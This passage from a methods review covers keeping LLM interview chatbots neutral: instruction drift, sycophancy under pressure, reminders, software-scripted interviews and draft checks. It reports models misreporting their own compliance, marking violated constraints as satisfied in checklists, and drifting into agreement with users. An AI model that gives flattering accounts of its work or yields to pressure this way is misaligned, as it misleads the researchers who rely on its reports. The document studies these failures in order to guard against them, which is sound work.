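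Another of Xiang's experiments suggests why some instructions last longer than others. After 512 tokens of free writing, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the latest text with 81 to 84 percent accuracy, but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a different genre. The language survived because each French sentence makes the next one likely to be French. Praise may persist in the same way, with one "Great!" in a chatbot's early replies making another more likely. If so, the first few replies deserve care, though the experiment used only three sets of prompts and didn't test praise.

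### Rules that models can recite and still break

If models drift only because they forget their instructions, they should have trouble stating those instructions after drifting. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with a benchmark, DriftBench. It contains 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources, and a few forbidden moves. Seven models wrote proposals for these briefs under a system prompt that told them to stay faithful to the brief. In the main condition, the user then asked for improvements over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component".

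After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model to restate the objective and constraints, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't influence the next proposal. Average accuracy was 97.3 percent. The only failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a length limit cut off its answers. With a higher limit, it too passed every time.

Their proposals were much less faithful. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 7.9 percent of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's stretched or violated at least one constraint that the model could restate. Most of these were stretches rather than outright violations. The rates depend heavily on the judge, and with GPT-5.4, which was stricter, they ranged from 42.1 to 98.7 percent. Human raters who didn't know the model or the condition found an outright violation in 7.7 percent of proposals written in one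 go and in 36.6 percent of those written under pressure, so the effect isn't an artefact of automated scoring.

This doesn't refute the attention account. The brief was still in the conversation, and a direct question about the constraints probably draws the model's attention to them, which writing a proposal does not. Kruthof acknowledges that the question measures only whether the model can reproduce the constraints when asked. But the conversation's growing length can't be the whole explanation, because what the user asked for also mattered. In another condition the user wrote only "Continue." for the same number of turns, and adherence was about a third of a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than under pressure.

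The timing also fits pressure better than gradual fading, because most of the increase in violations followed the first request for an improvement. When the Opus judge scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turn by turn, the share of proposals that broke or stretched a constraint rose from 42.1 percent at the first turn to 78.9 percent at the second and 86.8 percent at the fifth.

Asking a chatbot in a pilot to repeat its instructions is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them, and asking it to check its own work is not much better. The DriftBench prompts told the models to end with a checklist of the constraints. The checklists from the five commercial models included 229 cases where the proposal had stretched or violated the listed constraint. The models marked the constraint as satisfied in 223 of those cases and flagged a problem in none.

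Kruthof also tried reminders, in the form of extra turns after the second and fourth that had the model reflect on the brief.

| Model | Runs that broke or stretched a constraint, pressure only | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |

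The stricter judge scored Sonnet 4.6, while Opus scored the other models, so Sonnet's rates aren't comparable with the rest. The reminders clearly helped Qwen3 and may have helped Sonnet, but did little or nothing for the other three. A researcher can't assume that a reminder that works on one model will work on another.

### Drift that levels off

Drift might continue until nothing remains of the instructions, or it might stop at some level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They measured drift as the difference between a model's predictions for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reliable stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. (The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.) They describe its course with the recurrence

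D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here D(t) is the divergence at turn t, g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. To fit the equation to data, they assume g is linear in D, with the form a + bD. If b is negative, a model that has drifted far tends to drift less at the next turn, and the divergence stops changing on average at D* = −a/b.

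Suppose a = 4 and b = −0.5, with no random variation. A model that starts at 0 moves to 4, then 6, 7 and 7.5, and approaches 8. If a reminder at every turn subtracts 1, the model moves to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 instead, and approaches 6. On this account, reminders lower the level at which drift settles but don't remove drift, and it returns to the old level if the reminders stop.

Dongre and colleagues estimated the levels in an eight-turn rewriting task. The system prompt required three bullet points, a formal tone and a limited length, while the user made requests such as "Add a personal anecdote". With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for Llama 3.1 70B.

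The fitted numbers support the theory less than they seem to. For the 70B model, b was −1.05. If the divergence at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average, b would also be near −1, even with no force pulling the model back, because an unusually high draw is usually followed by a lower one. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44. The recurrence multiplies the distance from the settling level by 1 + b at each turn, which here is −1.44, so the swings would grow and the divergence would never settle at 17.6. The data do show that the divergence didn't climb steadily over these short conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence in DriftBench followed a similar course, dropping suddenly and then leveling off.

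A stable level of divergence may still be unacceptable, for example if a chatbot settles at praising every other answer. A second task, in which the models played customers dealing with a shop or an airline, gave a more useful result for researchers. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

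### Pressure from participants

The most obvious way for participants to put pressure on an interviewer is to keep asking for its opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined how the stance of ten models changed over five turns with users who held set views. In 44 percent of the 289 conversations with complete ratings, the model did not share the user's view at the start but did by the end. When asked directly for an opinion, models typically began by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, then gradually gave way. When the user argued a case without asking for an opinion, models conceded the user's points from the first turn.

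A pilot in which someone asks for the chatbot's opinion only once will therefore miss most of the problem. The tester should ask four or five times, with growing impatience. The system prompt should also say that the scripted refusal applies every time the participant asks, because a model may respond differently when a request is repeated. It is harder to handle participants who argue for a view without asking the chatbot for its opinion, since people explaining their views to an interviewer are doing this most of the time. Limiting the chatbot to questions gives it less opportunity to agree.

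Participants may also tell the chatbot that it is wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time when the user simply asked whether they were sure. This matters more for a balanced discussion partner, which might drop the argument that the participant disputes, than for an interviewer, which has few answers to defend. But if a participant objects that limits on yearly rent increases are not really rent control, an interviewer may accept a new definition for that person alone.

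Tests of this kind usually record only whether the model changed its answer. The same paper points out that this groups very different replies together, because a model can keep its position while apologising for it. *FIGS* (2026) similarly distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. "That sounds like a difficult time for your uncle" acknowledges a concern, whereas "Rent control does ruin small landlords" endorses a claim. A study that allows sympathy but forbids agreement has to score the two separately. Most tests are also much shorter than an interview. *SPINE* (2026) notes that one of the main earlier benchmarks used five turns, and extends its own conversations to as many as 25, with each challenge responding to the model's previous reply.

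Even a friendly participant may make the chatbot more agreeable over time. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without each student's history, which averaged 90 queries, and used a judge model to check whether the advice told the user that they had done anything wrong. They also tested a memory profile, a short summary of the user like those commercial chatbots keep.

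| Model | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% with a memory profile |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% with a memory profile |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25% with the conversation history |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +16% with a memory profile |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change with either |

The largest increases in agreeableness came from memory profiles, which are much shorter than the conversations they summarise, so length can't explain those increases. Knowledge about the user seems to matter more. Length or unrelated text may still contribute, because artificial conversations unrelated to the user also made Llama 4 Scout 15 percent more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 percent more agreeable.

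Similarly, political explanations moved closer to a student's own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model could infer those views from the history. GPT-4.1 mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. An interview about politics gives the model those views. In a study with several sessions, researchers can limit the problem by starting each session without a summary of the earlier ones, unless the design requires continuity.

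Sometimes a participant asks for something the system prompt rules out, such as a joke or a list of arguments. Earlier work on conflicting format instructions found that models followed the user by default. Newer evidence suggests this depends a good deal on the model. Every model in DriftBench received the same requests under the same system prompt, yet on the Opus judge's ratings GPT-5.4 rarely strayed and Llama 3.3 70B nearly always did. In one example from Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task, GPT-4.1 stayed within the word limit throughout, while Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it by the second turn and returned to it after a reminder. When participants are likely to push back, choosing a resistant model may help more than adding another sentence to the prompt, since the DriftBench prompt already included an instruction to maintain fidelity and most models strayed anyway.

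### Five kinds of reminder in 28-turn conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest comparison of reminders on current models. The study compared ways to keep simulated students in character. Developers use these students to test teaching software, and a student that gradually stops behaving as the system prompt describes is no use for that.

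They ran 1,200 conversations on four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with either strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek played the friend. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest four messages on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Their ratings agreed closely.

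Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the students showed few signs of ADHD. Leins and colleagues compared this with three kinds of intervention:

- Reinjection, which repeats the full description of the student.
- A short reminder, two sentences long, to remember the persona in the system prompt and continue in a way that reflects it.
- A specific correction, for which a monitoring model received the description, the last four messages and a comparison of current and initial ratings on each item, and wrote two to four sentences about what to change.

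The software delivered reinjections and short reminders either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or adaptively, whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. It sent specific corrections only adaptively. It removed each intervention from the conversation after the model had replied once.

| Intervention | First score | Final score | Reduction in the rate of drift after turn 8 |
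|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Reinjection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Reinjection, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every intervention slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages describe only what happened after turn 8, because no intervention came earlier. Without reminders, the score fell by about 2.4 points every four turns after turn 8, or 12 points in all, so roughly 8 of the 20 points were lost between the first rating and the second. Over the whole conversation, specific corrections reduced the loss by about 61 percent, from 19.9 points to 7.7. Most of the remaining loss probably occurred before the first correction. Starting earlier might have prevented some of it, but the experiment didn't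 test this.

Adaptive timing had no overall advantage (p = 0.77). It also used more interventions, with a median of four adaptive reinjections or five adaptive short reminders per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that an adaptive system always acts late, since it intervenes only after the model has drifted past the threshold. A different threshold might work better.

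Reinjection was slightly better than the short reminder. The difference was statistically reliable when the researchers pooled all the conversations, but not when they analyzed strong and moderate symptoms separately. For moderate symptoms, the short reminder was not reliably better than no reminder. Perhaps a vague reference to the system prompt is enough to restore a character only when its traits are pronounced.

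The effects wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between two ratings if there was a reinjection between them, and fell by 5.2 points if there wasn't. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep early drop, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The last reminder on the fixed schedule also came just before the final rating, so the final scores make those conversations look better than they typically were.

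In a follow-up, Leins and colleagues reminded the model every four turns from turn 8 to turn 24. The final scores were similar to those under the sparser schedule, as expected, because both schedules ended with a reminder. At turn 24, when the model had just received a reminder only under the denser schedule, scores under that schedule were 4.6 points higher with reinjection and 3.4 points higher with the short reminder.

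### The lead of the specific corrections

The 87 percent reduction probably overstates how much better specific corrections are, because the monitoring model saw the same 18 questionnaire items that the judges used to score the result. If the rating for fidgeting had dropped, the monitor could tell the student to fidget, and the rating would recover whether or not the student had become more believable. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the condition combined several advantages, including recent context, item-by-item ratings and an extra model, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

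The corrections steered the student back towards how it had behaved in the first four turns, which may not have matched the description very well. This would be a serious flaw in an interviewer, because if the chatbot praised the first two answers it received, a monitor built this way would keep it praising. The target should therefore come from the written instructions.

The scoring may also have made the drift look larger than it was, because the judges saw only the latest four messages. A student who described losing her homework at turn 3 has no reason to mention it again at turn 23, but her score would fall if she didn't. This wouldn't explain the differences between the conditions, but it may account for part of the steep decline without reminders. No human raters checked the scores.

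### From simulated students to interviewers

Leins and colleagues left out students with mild or no assigned symptoms because earlier work had found little drift in them. This suggests that drift is largely a return to the model's default behaviour, and that a role close to the default drifts less. A neutral interviewer resembles the default in some respects but not in others.

| Instruction | Likely distance from the default | Expected drift |
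|---|---|---|
| Be polite and stay on the topic | Small | Little |
| Ask about what the participant said | Moderate | Some, perhaps towards generic questions |
| Give no opinion | Small at first, larger under pressure | Depends on the participant |
| Ask one question per message | Large for GPT-4o | Considerable |
| Give no praise | Large for GPT-4o | Considerable |

These expectations are inferences from GPT-4o's behaviour in the career-reflection trial and from the studies above. Nobody has run the Leins experiment with an interviewer, and a newer model that behaves differently would need a different table. For some rules, drift may not be the main problem. GPT-4o stacked questions in that trial whether or not the prompt forbade it, so a reminder would have had no earlier compliance to restore.

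The conversations also differ in who does most of the talking. In the simulation, the model playing the student did, because the friend was a sympathetic listener who asked short questions. When a model is the interviewer, its replies are short and the participant supplies most of the text. On Li and colleagues' account of attention, this should weaken the system prompt faster. But an interviewer does much the same thing at every turn, so its own earlier questions may help keep it on task. The studies don't show which effect is stronger.

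For most research teams, fixed reinjection is still a reasonable starting point because it needs no monitoring model and gives every participant the same treatment at the same turn. Leins and colleagues recommend it as a simple baseline for simulated students. Each reminder's effect fades within a few replies and drift can begin early, so it makes sense to reinject more often than every eight turns and to start sooner. The software can add the instructions after the participant's latest message and leave them out of the saved history, so that copies don't fill the conversation. However, none of these studies tested transient reinjection at every turn, and it could make an interviewer stiff or lead it to mention its instructions.

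Leins and colleagues inserted their reminder as a user message that began with "System:", so it ranked no higher in the instruction hierarchy than the participant's own words. Where the service accepts developer or system messages in the middle of a conversation, one of those is probably a better place for the reminder. It also keeps the model from treating the reminder as something the participant wrote.

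When the full system prompt is too long to repeat at every turn, a short reminder can state the rule itself instead of pointing back to the prompt. For the rent control interview, it might read:

> Write one question about something the participant has said, and nothing else. If one of the scripted replies or codes in your instructions applies, use it instead.

This reminder is more specific than the one Leins and colleagues tested, and it describes the wanted behaviour without naming praise. It contains only the rules that a model is most likely to drop. It may work better than "remember your instructions", but that is a guess, which a pilot can check by comparing late turns with and without the reminder.

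Specific corrections could also suit an interviewer, because many of its lapses are easy to describe. A second model monitoring the interview might send the message, "Your last two messages each contained two questions. Ask only one." But a correction arrives after the participant has read the faulty message, whereas software can check a draft before showing it. The monitor's judgement may also vary between participants. If it flags agreement with conservative views more readily than agreement with liberal ones, it will make the interviewer stricter with one side, so researchers would have to test the monitor for slant as carefully as the chatbot.

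## Fixing the script in software and leaving the follow-ups to the model

Reminders slow a model's drift away from its instructions, but the model still runs the whole interview and can reword a question, skip it or ask it too early. Researchers can prevent this by writing the main questions in advance and having a program display them in order, so that the model writes only the follow-up questions in between.

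### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a researcher puts two main questions in an interview guide, the file that the program works from: "What do you think about rent control?" and "What experience, if any, have you had with it?" She allows two follow-ups to each. In a system built like AInterviewer, the platform by Gårdhus and colleagues, with a cap on follow-ups added, the interview would start roughly like this.

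1. The program displays the first question exactly as the researcher wrote it. The participant replies that she opposes rent control because her uncle had to sell a flat he could no longer afford to maintain.
2. The program sends the reply to a classifier, a model that answers a single yes-or-no question. Here the question is whether the participant refused to answer, and the classifier returns "no".
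3. The program checks its count of follow-ups. It has used none of the two, so it asks another model to write one. This model receives the transcript, the researcher's notes on the topic and any follow-ups she has suggested.
4. The model writes, "Could you tell me more about what happened with the flat?" The program displays the question and adds one to its count.
5. After the second follow-up, the program moves on, however interesting the answer was. A classifier first checks whether the participant has already answered the next main question.
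6. If she hasn't, the program displays that question as written. If she has, a third model can reword it to take account of what she said.

Researchers can switch off the last step, the rewording, so that everyone gets the same words, but some people will then be asked a question they have just answered, which may make the chatbot seem inattentive. If the rewording stays on, a model writes part of the main question and may narrow it. In one of the platform's examples, a question about using AI at work becomes one about the particular writing tasks the person had mentioned. To avoid both problems, a researcher could write a fixed sentence, such as "You may have touched on this already", and have the program add it whenever the classifier returns "yes".

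### Four ways to divide the work

*Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (Chopra and Haaland, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, which ran on GPT-4 and interviewed 395 Americans about why they owned no shares. The software follows a decision tree and calls separate copies of the model, each with its own instructions. One copy judges whether the participant's message fits the interview. If it doesn't, the software sends a prewritten message inviting the person to rephrase or decline, and it ends the interview after more than five such messages. The software then checks whether the current topic has reached the question limit set in the plan. If it hasn't, a second copy writes a follow-up. If it has, a third summarises the conversation so far and a fourth writes a question to open the next topic.

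Only the first question and the last two had fixed wording, so GPT-4 wrote 15 of the 18 questions in a full interview. The software guaranteed that everyone got the same topics in the same order, with the same number of questions on each, but it couldn't make the topics neutral. For the second topic, GPT-4 had to explore the "perceived barriers or challenges preventing them" from investing, which presupposes that something was stopping them. Somebody who considers shares a bad investment would face several questions built on that assumption. A researcher can at least find such a problem by reading the plan before anyone takes part.

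The model that writes follow-ups receives a summary of earlier topics and only the current topic in full, so its instructions make up more of its input. That might reduce drift, though Chopra and Haaland didn't test this. But a model also writes the summary, and if it leaves out a participant's qualification, later questions will build on a view she doesn't quite hold.

The interviewer in *Can AI interview?* has a tighter script. Its guide, on how university students seek academic help, has two sections, each with a yes-or-no question followed by six open questions. Most of the open questions have suggested follow-ups and a limit on their number, between one and five. The interviewer uses three agents (model calls with separate tasks), one to classify answers, one to reword main questions and one to write follow-ups. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for the classifier and 0.7 for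 the other two. They wanted the interview to stay based on questions they could justify on theoretical and ethical grounds.

OpenHermes 2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model behind all three agents, ran on the researchers' own server, so no provider could change it mid-study and give later participants a different interviewer. They would have preferred a model with documented training data, because undocumented data may hide biases, but the one they tried, OLMo 7B, didn't interview well enough.

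The strictest design comes from a different field, counsellor training. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a chatbot that plays a bullied child so that new helpline counsellors can practise. Rules track what the child believes and wants, such as how far the child trusts the counsellor. Llama 3.2 matches what the trainee writes to one of 38 known intentions, such as asking how the child feels. The rules then update the child's state and select four example replies, and the model writes a new reply based on them. In a small test, the model identified all 14 intentions in 12 messages, while the older rule-based software identified 12 of the 14.

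If no intention matches, the model answers without any examples, which keeps the conversation going. Of the 37 people who tried both versions, 26 preferred the one with the language model. In an interview, though, this bypass would leave the model without examples when a participant says something the researcher didn't foresee, and researchers ask open questions mainly to get such answers. A neutral interviewer could fall back on a fixed question instead.

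| Design | What the software fixes | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chopra and Haaland | First question, last two questions, order of topics, number of questions on each | Wording of all other questions, what the summaries contain, which messages don't fit |
| AInterviewer | Main questions and their order, and their wording if researchers turn off rewording | Follow-ups, whether someone has answered or refused, when to stop following up |
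| *Can AI interview?* | Main questions, their order, maximum number of follow-ups | Follow-ups, rewording, whether to skip a question as already answered |
| Al Owayyed and colleagues | The character's state and the examples for each reply | What the trainee meant, final wording, the whole reply when nothing matches |

All four projects leave some wording to a model, so none can guarantee that a message contains no praise or leading content. Gårdhus and colleagues acknowledge that the model's output still varies randomly and may steer the conversation towards unintended topics. None of the projects tested whether its design was more neutral than a single long prompt.

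Tighter control may also make an interviewer less responsive. In *MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025), a supervisor model oversees the model that writes the questions. In the comparison described earlier, MimiTalk was worse than SparkMe at building on people's answers, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this to the supervisor.

### Forty-one interviews with a human comparison

*Can AI interview?* has the best evidence on how well a scripted design works. The students and their interviewers sat in adjacent rooms and typed into the same chat interface. Two people with some training in qualitative interviewing conducted the human interviews, using the same guide as the AI. The students knew whether their interviewer was a human or an AI.

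| | AI (20 interviews) | Human (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Participant's text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Median duration | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Time to produce a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Skipped questions | 22 | 0 |

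The AI collected 65 percent more text because it asked more than twice as many questions. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, although that difference wasn't statistically reliable. The number of questions also reflects the guide as much as the model, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached 44 questions, the most that the guide allowed. A cap in software can therefore become a target, so researchers should set it at the number of follow-ups they want, not the most they would tolerate.

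Five students, all interviewed by the AI, used the skip button. They may have felt less rude skipping a machine's question, or the later follow-ups may have become repetitive. Skipping could undermine neutrality if one political camp tires of the questions sooner than the other.

The lack of a detected difference in specificity doesn't show that the two kinds of interviewer were equally good. With so few interviews, human interviewers could have had an advantage of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, or 0.9 points if the first day is left out. The two coders' agreement on specificity also fell slightly short of the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

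The researchers discarded the first day's four AI interviews because of the malfunction mentioned earlier. They kept that day's four human interviews, which happened to contain less specific answers than the later ones. Both decisions probably make the AI look somewhat better.

The malfunction happened even in a system with a fixed guide, which shows how much can go wrong in the parts a model writes. Simple code might have caught the repeated questions and the long off-topic passages before the students saw them, by comparing each new question with the earlier ones and rejecting anything longer than, say, forty words.

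### What responsive follow-ups add

If the follow-ups are the risky part, a researcher could script those as well. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2025) tested what a study would lose by doing so. In the experiment, 399 employees of a large technology company discussed with a chatbot which values AI systems should respect. The chatbot asked each person three main questions, with two follow-ups apiece. For one group, the follow-ups always asked the person to elaborate and to give an example. For two other groups, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the follow-ups in response to the answers. One of these two groups also got a warm-up question and, at the end, a summary to confirm or contest.

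| | Fixed follow-ups | Generated follow-ups | Generated follow-ups and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (11-point scale) | 5.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Preference for the chatbot over a survey (11-point scale) | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Words written | 258 | 255 | 242 |

People clearly preferred the responsive chatbot, but they didn't write more. Two researchers coded 39 of the conversations and found that the responsive versions flowed more naturally, but the answers were no more relevant, clear or specific. In all three groups, people rarely explained why they held a view (32 percent of the coded segments) or gave concrete personal evidence (22 percent).

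The fixed version was a stronger baseline than it sounds because it always asked for an example. GPT-3.5-turbo often asked about hypothetical cases or people in general, and got general answers. With only 13 coded conversations per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Geiecke and Jaravel contrast these results with their own GPT-4o interviews, which sociologists rated as richer than answers typed into text boxes. But people typing into text boxes get no follow-up questions, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of responsive questions from the benefit of more questions.

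*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* has a design that could separate them. Participants in its second group answered three to five follow-ups that the model had written for them and four fixed ones that everyone got. Six participants had nothing useful to say in reply to one of the fixed questions, usually because they couldn't think of the kind of experience it asked about.

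Generated follow-ups also introduced opinions, which fixed ones can't do unless the researcher writes them in. In one conversation, Cuevas and colleagues' chatbot wrote, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias", before asking its question. The researchers found that such remarks often appeared when the chatbot acknowledged an answer.

Even flawless follow-ups may affect what people think. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, published by Ohio State's Democracy Institute, describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs. Some talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions, while others took an ordinary survey. People gave the chatbot more thoughtful answers, but explaining their reasons also seemed to polarise their opinions slightly. A researcher who needs to measure opinions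 unaffected by follow-ups should therefore do so before asking the first one.

These results make fixed follow-ups a serious option for studies where neutrality matters more than depth. The case for generated follow-ups is stronger when people might abandon a dull interview, or when the researcher wants to learn about reasons that fixed questions would miss. Newer models may also write better follow-ups than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

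### Checking a draft before the participant sees it

Researchers who do want generated follow-ups can use a draft check, which, unlike the monitoring model that corrects drift, holds each message back until it passes.

Code can do the simplest tests almost instantly. It can count words and question marks, search for openers such as "Great", and look for repeated questions. A second model can then answer a short list of questions about the draft:

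- Does it ask exactly one question?
- Does it praise or reassure the participant?
- Does it express an opinion or agree with one?
- Does it mention an argument, person or consequence that the participant hasn't mentioned?

Suppose the draft reads, "That makes sense. Did the repairs cost too much, and did he try raising the rent first?" It has one question mark and no obvious compliment, so a simple code check would pass it. A second model should reject it because it endorses the answer, asks two questions and suggests something the uncle might have done.

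A study by Cuevas and colleagues shows why the meaning needs checking. They allowed their chatbot only one question per turn, yet in one message it asked for an example and then added, "and why do you think end-users don't need to know this information?"

When a draft fails, the program can request another. If that fails too, it can display a fixed question, such as "Could you tell me more about that?" This fallback keeps the interview from stalling, but a poor model will trigger it often. Suppose 52 percent of drafts contain praise, as GPT-4o's messages did in the second run of the career-reflection trial, and the checker catches 90 percent of those and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the clean ones. If second drafts fail at the same rate, about 8 percent of the messages participants see will still contain praise, and 24 percent will be the fallback question. A draft check therefore works best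 with a prompt that already prevents most lapses.

A cheaper method, which needs no second model, is to have the model put its question in a separate, labelled field and display only that field. Cuevas and colleagues used structured output of this kind. They had the model write down the participant's opinion, the reasons given and anything still unanswered before it wrote a question, and found that the questions became more relevant. Displaying only the question removes any separate "I completely agree", but not praise inside the question itself.

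A person can also check the model's questions. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), participants led interviews on topics they had chosen, alongside a co-interviewer whose questions came from GPT-4o. A researcher asked the model for one to three candidate questions at a time and decided which to ask, if any, and when. This suits a small study or a pilot, but it brings back the cost of a human interviewer, and the person choosing the questions may have political leanings too.

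Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove validating language from their control chatbot's drafts, rewriting the drafts instead of rejecting them. This avoids the fallback question, but a rewrite can introduce its own mistakes and needs the same check.

### The cost in delay

Every check takes time. Participants in Chopra and Haaland's study usually waited between two and nine seconds for a question, with a median of about six. The researchers also tried having three specialised models each propose a question, one for clarification, one for depth and one for breadth, and a fourth choose among them. This improved the questions but increased the wait to 15 or 20 seconds, which the researchers considered too long.

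Geiecke and Jaravel's single model replied with almost no delay, partly because of streaming, which displays the first words of a message while the model is still writing the rest. Streaming isn't possible when drafts are checked, because the program can't withhold a compliment that the participant is already reading. The participant therefore has to wait for the model to finish the draft and then for the check.

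Those waits are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2026) gives newer figures for its chat interface, tested with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first characters appeared after a median of 0.6 to 2.0 seconds with streaming and 1.3 to 3.1 seconds without it. If a check takes as long as a draft, a checked message would typically appear after about three to six seconds, and a message that needed a second draft after about five to twelve. A checker that returns only "yes" or "no" should be faster, and several checks can run at the same time.

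The slowest replies are a bigger problem than the typical ones. Without streaming, one reply in twenty took more than 3.5 seconds to start appearing in the fastest setup and more than 17 seconds in the slowest, depending on the model, device and number of simultaneous chats. A program could display the fallback question if a reply exceeds a set time limit.

Participants may tolerate more delay than designers fear. The human interviewers in *Can AI interview?* needed 39 seconds per question. Al Owayyed and colleagues' chatbot took 15 to 25 seconds to reply, and they slowed the older rule-based version to match. Ten people complained about slow replies from the rule-based version and six about the newer one, so a wait may feel longer when the reply is disappointing.

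Matching the delays was good practice, and experiments with a neutral control arm need it too. If only the neutral chatbot has a draft check, it will reply more slowly than the other chatbot, and participants may react to the delay. Delays can also differ within one arm. If the checker rejects more drafts in conversations with opponents of rent control than with supporters, the opponents will wait longer. Holding every message for the same minimum time would hide most of these differences.

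### Matching each rule to a means of enforcement

The table sorts common neutrality rules by the simplest means that can enforce them. "Second model" means a classifier or a draft check.

| Rule | Enforced by | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same main questions, wording and order | Code | The questions themselves may be leading |
| Same maximum number of follow-ups | Code | The model may always use the maximum |
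| Replies under a set length | Code | A short reply can still contain praise |
| Same opening and closing messages | Code | If a model decides when to close, it may choose badly |
| One question per message | Code for question marks, second model for meaning | Two questions joined by "and" may pass |
| No praise | Second model, with code for common words | Approval may be too subtle to catch |
| Scripted reply to requests for an opinion | Second model spots the request, code displays the reply | The model may miss an indirect request |
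| No leading content | Second model, less reliably | The checker has to compare the draft with the whole interview |
| Following up the most important part of an answer | Prompt only | The model may pick a side issue |
| Equal curiosity about both sides' reasons | Prompt only | No single message reveals a breach |

Existing tools mainly cover the rules that code can enforce. Simple Chat, for instance, can limit the number of turns and close the chat with a set message. But it has no built-in filter for what the model writes, so researchers have to add the draft check themselves.

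The last rule is the hardest to enforce because a draft check covers only one conversation at a time. Researchers can enforce part of it in code by giving every participant the same first follow-up, such as "What are your main reasons for that view?", and letting the model write only the second.

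## Testing the chatbot before recruiting participants

A prompt or software check that keeps one model neutral may fail on another. Researchers can check for this before recruiting anyone by having the chatbot talk to simulated participants (played by language models) and counting how often it breaks each rule. They first write a test for each rule, then design simulated participants who make the rules hard to follow. They run full-length conversations, score them, revise the prompt, and repeat until the chatbot passes. They then make no further changes and launch the study.

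### Rules as pass or fail tests

A useful test defines failure clearly enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether the chatbot failed. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for conversations in which a chatbot breaks the rules of its role. The paper defines three grades for most rules: full adherence, partial deviation and clear breach. For its job interviewer, writing the candidate's answer is a clear breach of the rule on structured assessment, while a quick "good example" or "nice" is a partial deviation. A study that forbids praise would have to count "nice" as a failure, so researchers can copy the three grades but need their own definitions.

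For the sample prompt on rent control, the tests might look like this.

| Rule | The conversation fails if |
|---|---|
| One question per message | A message asks for two things, even with a single question mark |
| Nothing besides the question | A message contains any other words, apart from the scripted replies and codes |
| Only arguments the participant has mentioned | A question names a person, argument or consequence that the participant hasn't |
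| Scripted reply to requests for an opinion | The reply departs from the script or never comes |
| Code for stopping early | The chatbot asks another question after the participant says they want to stop |

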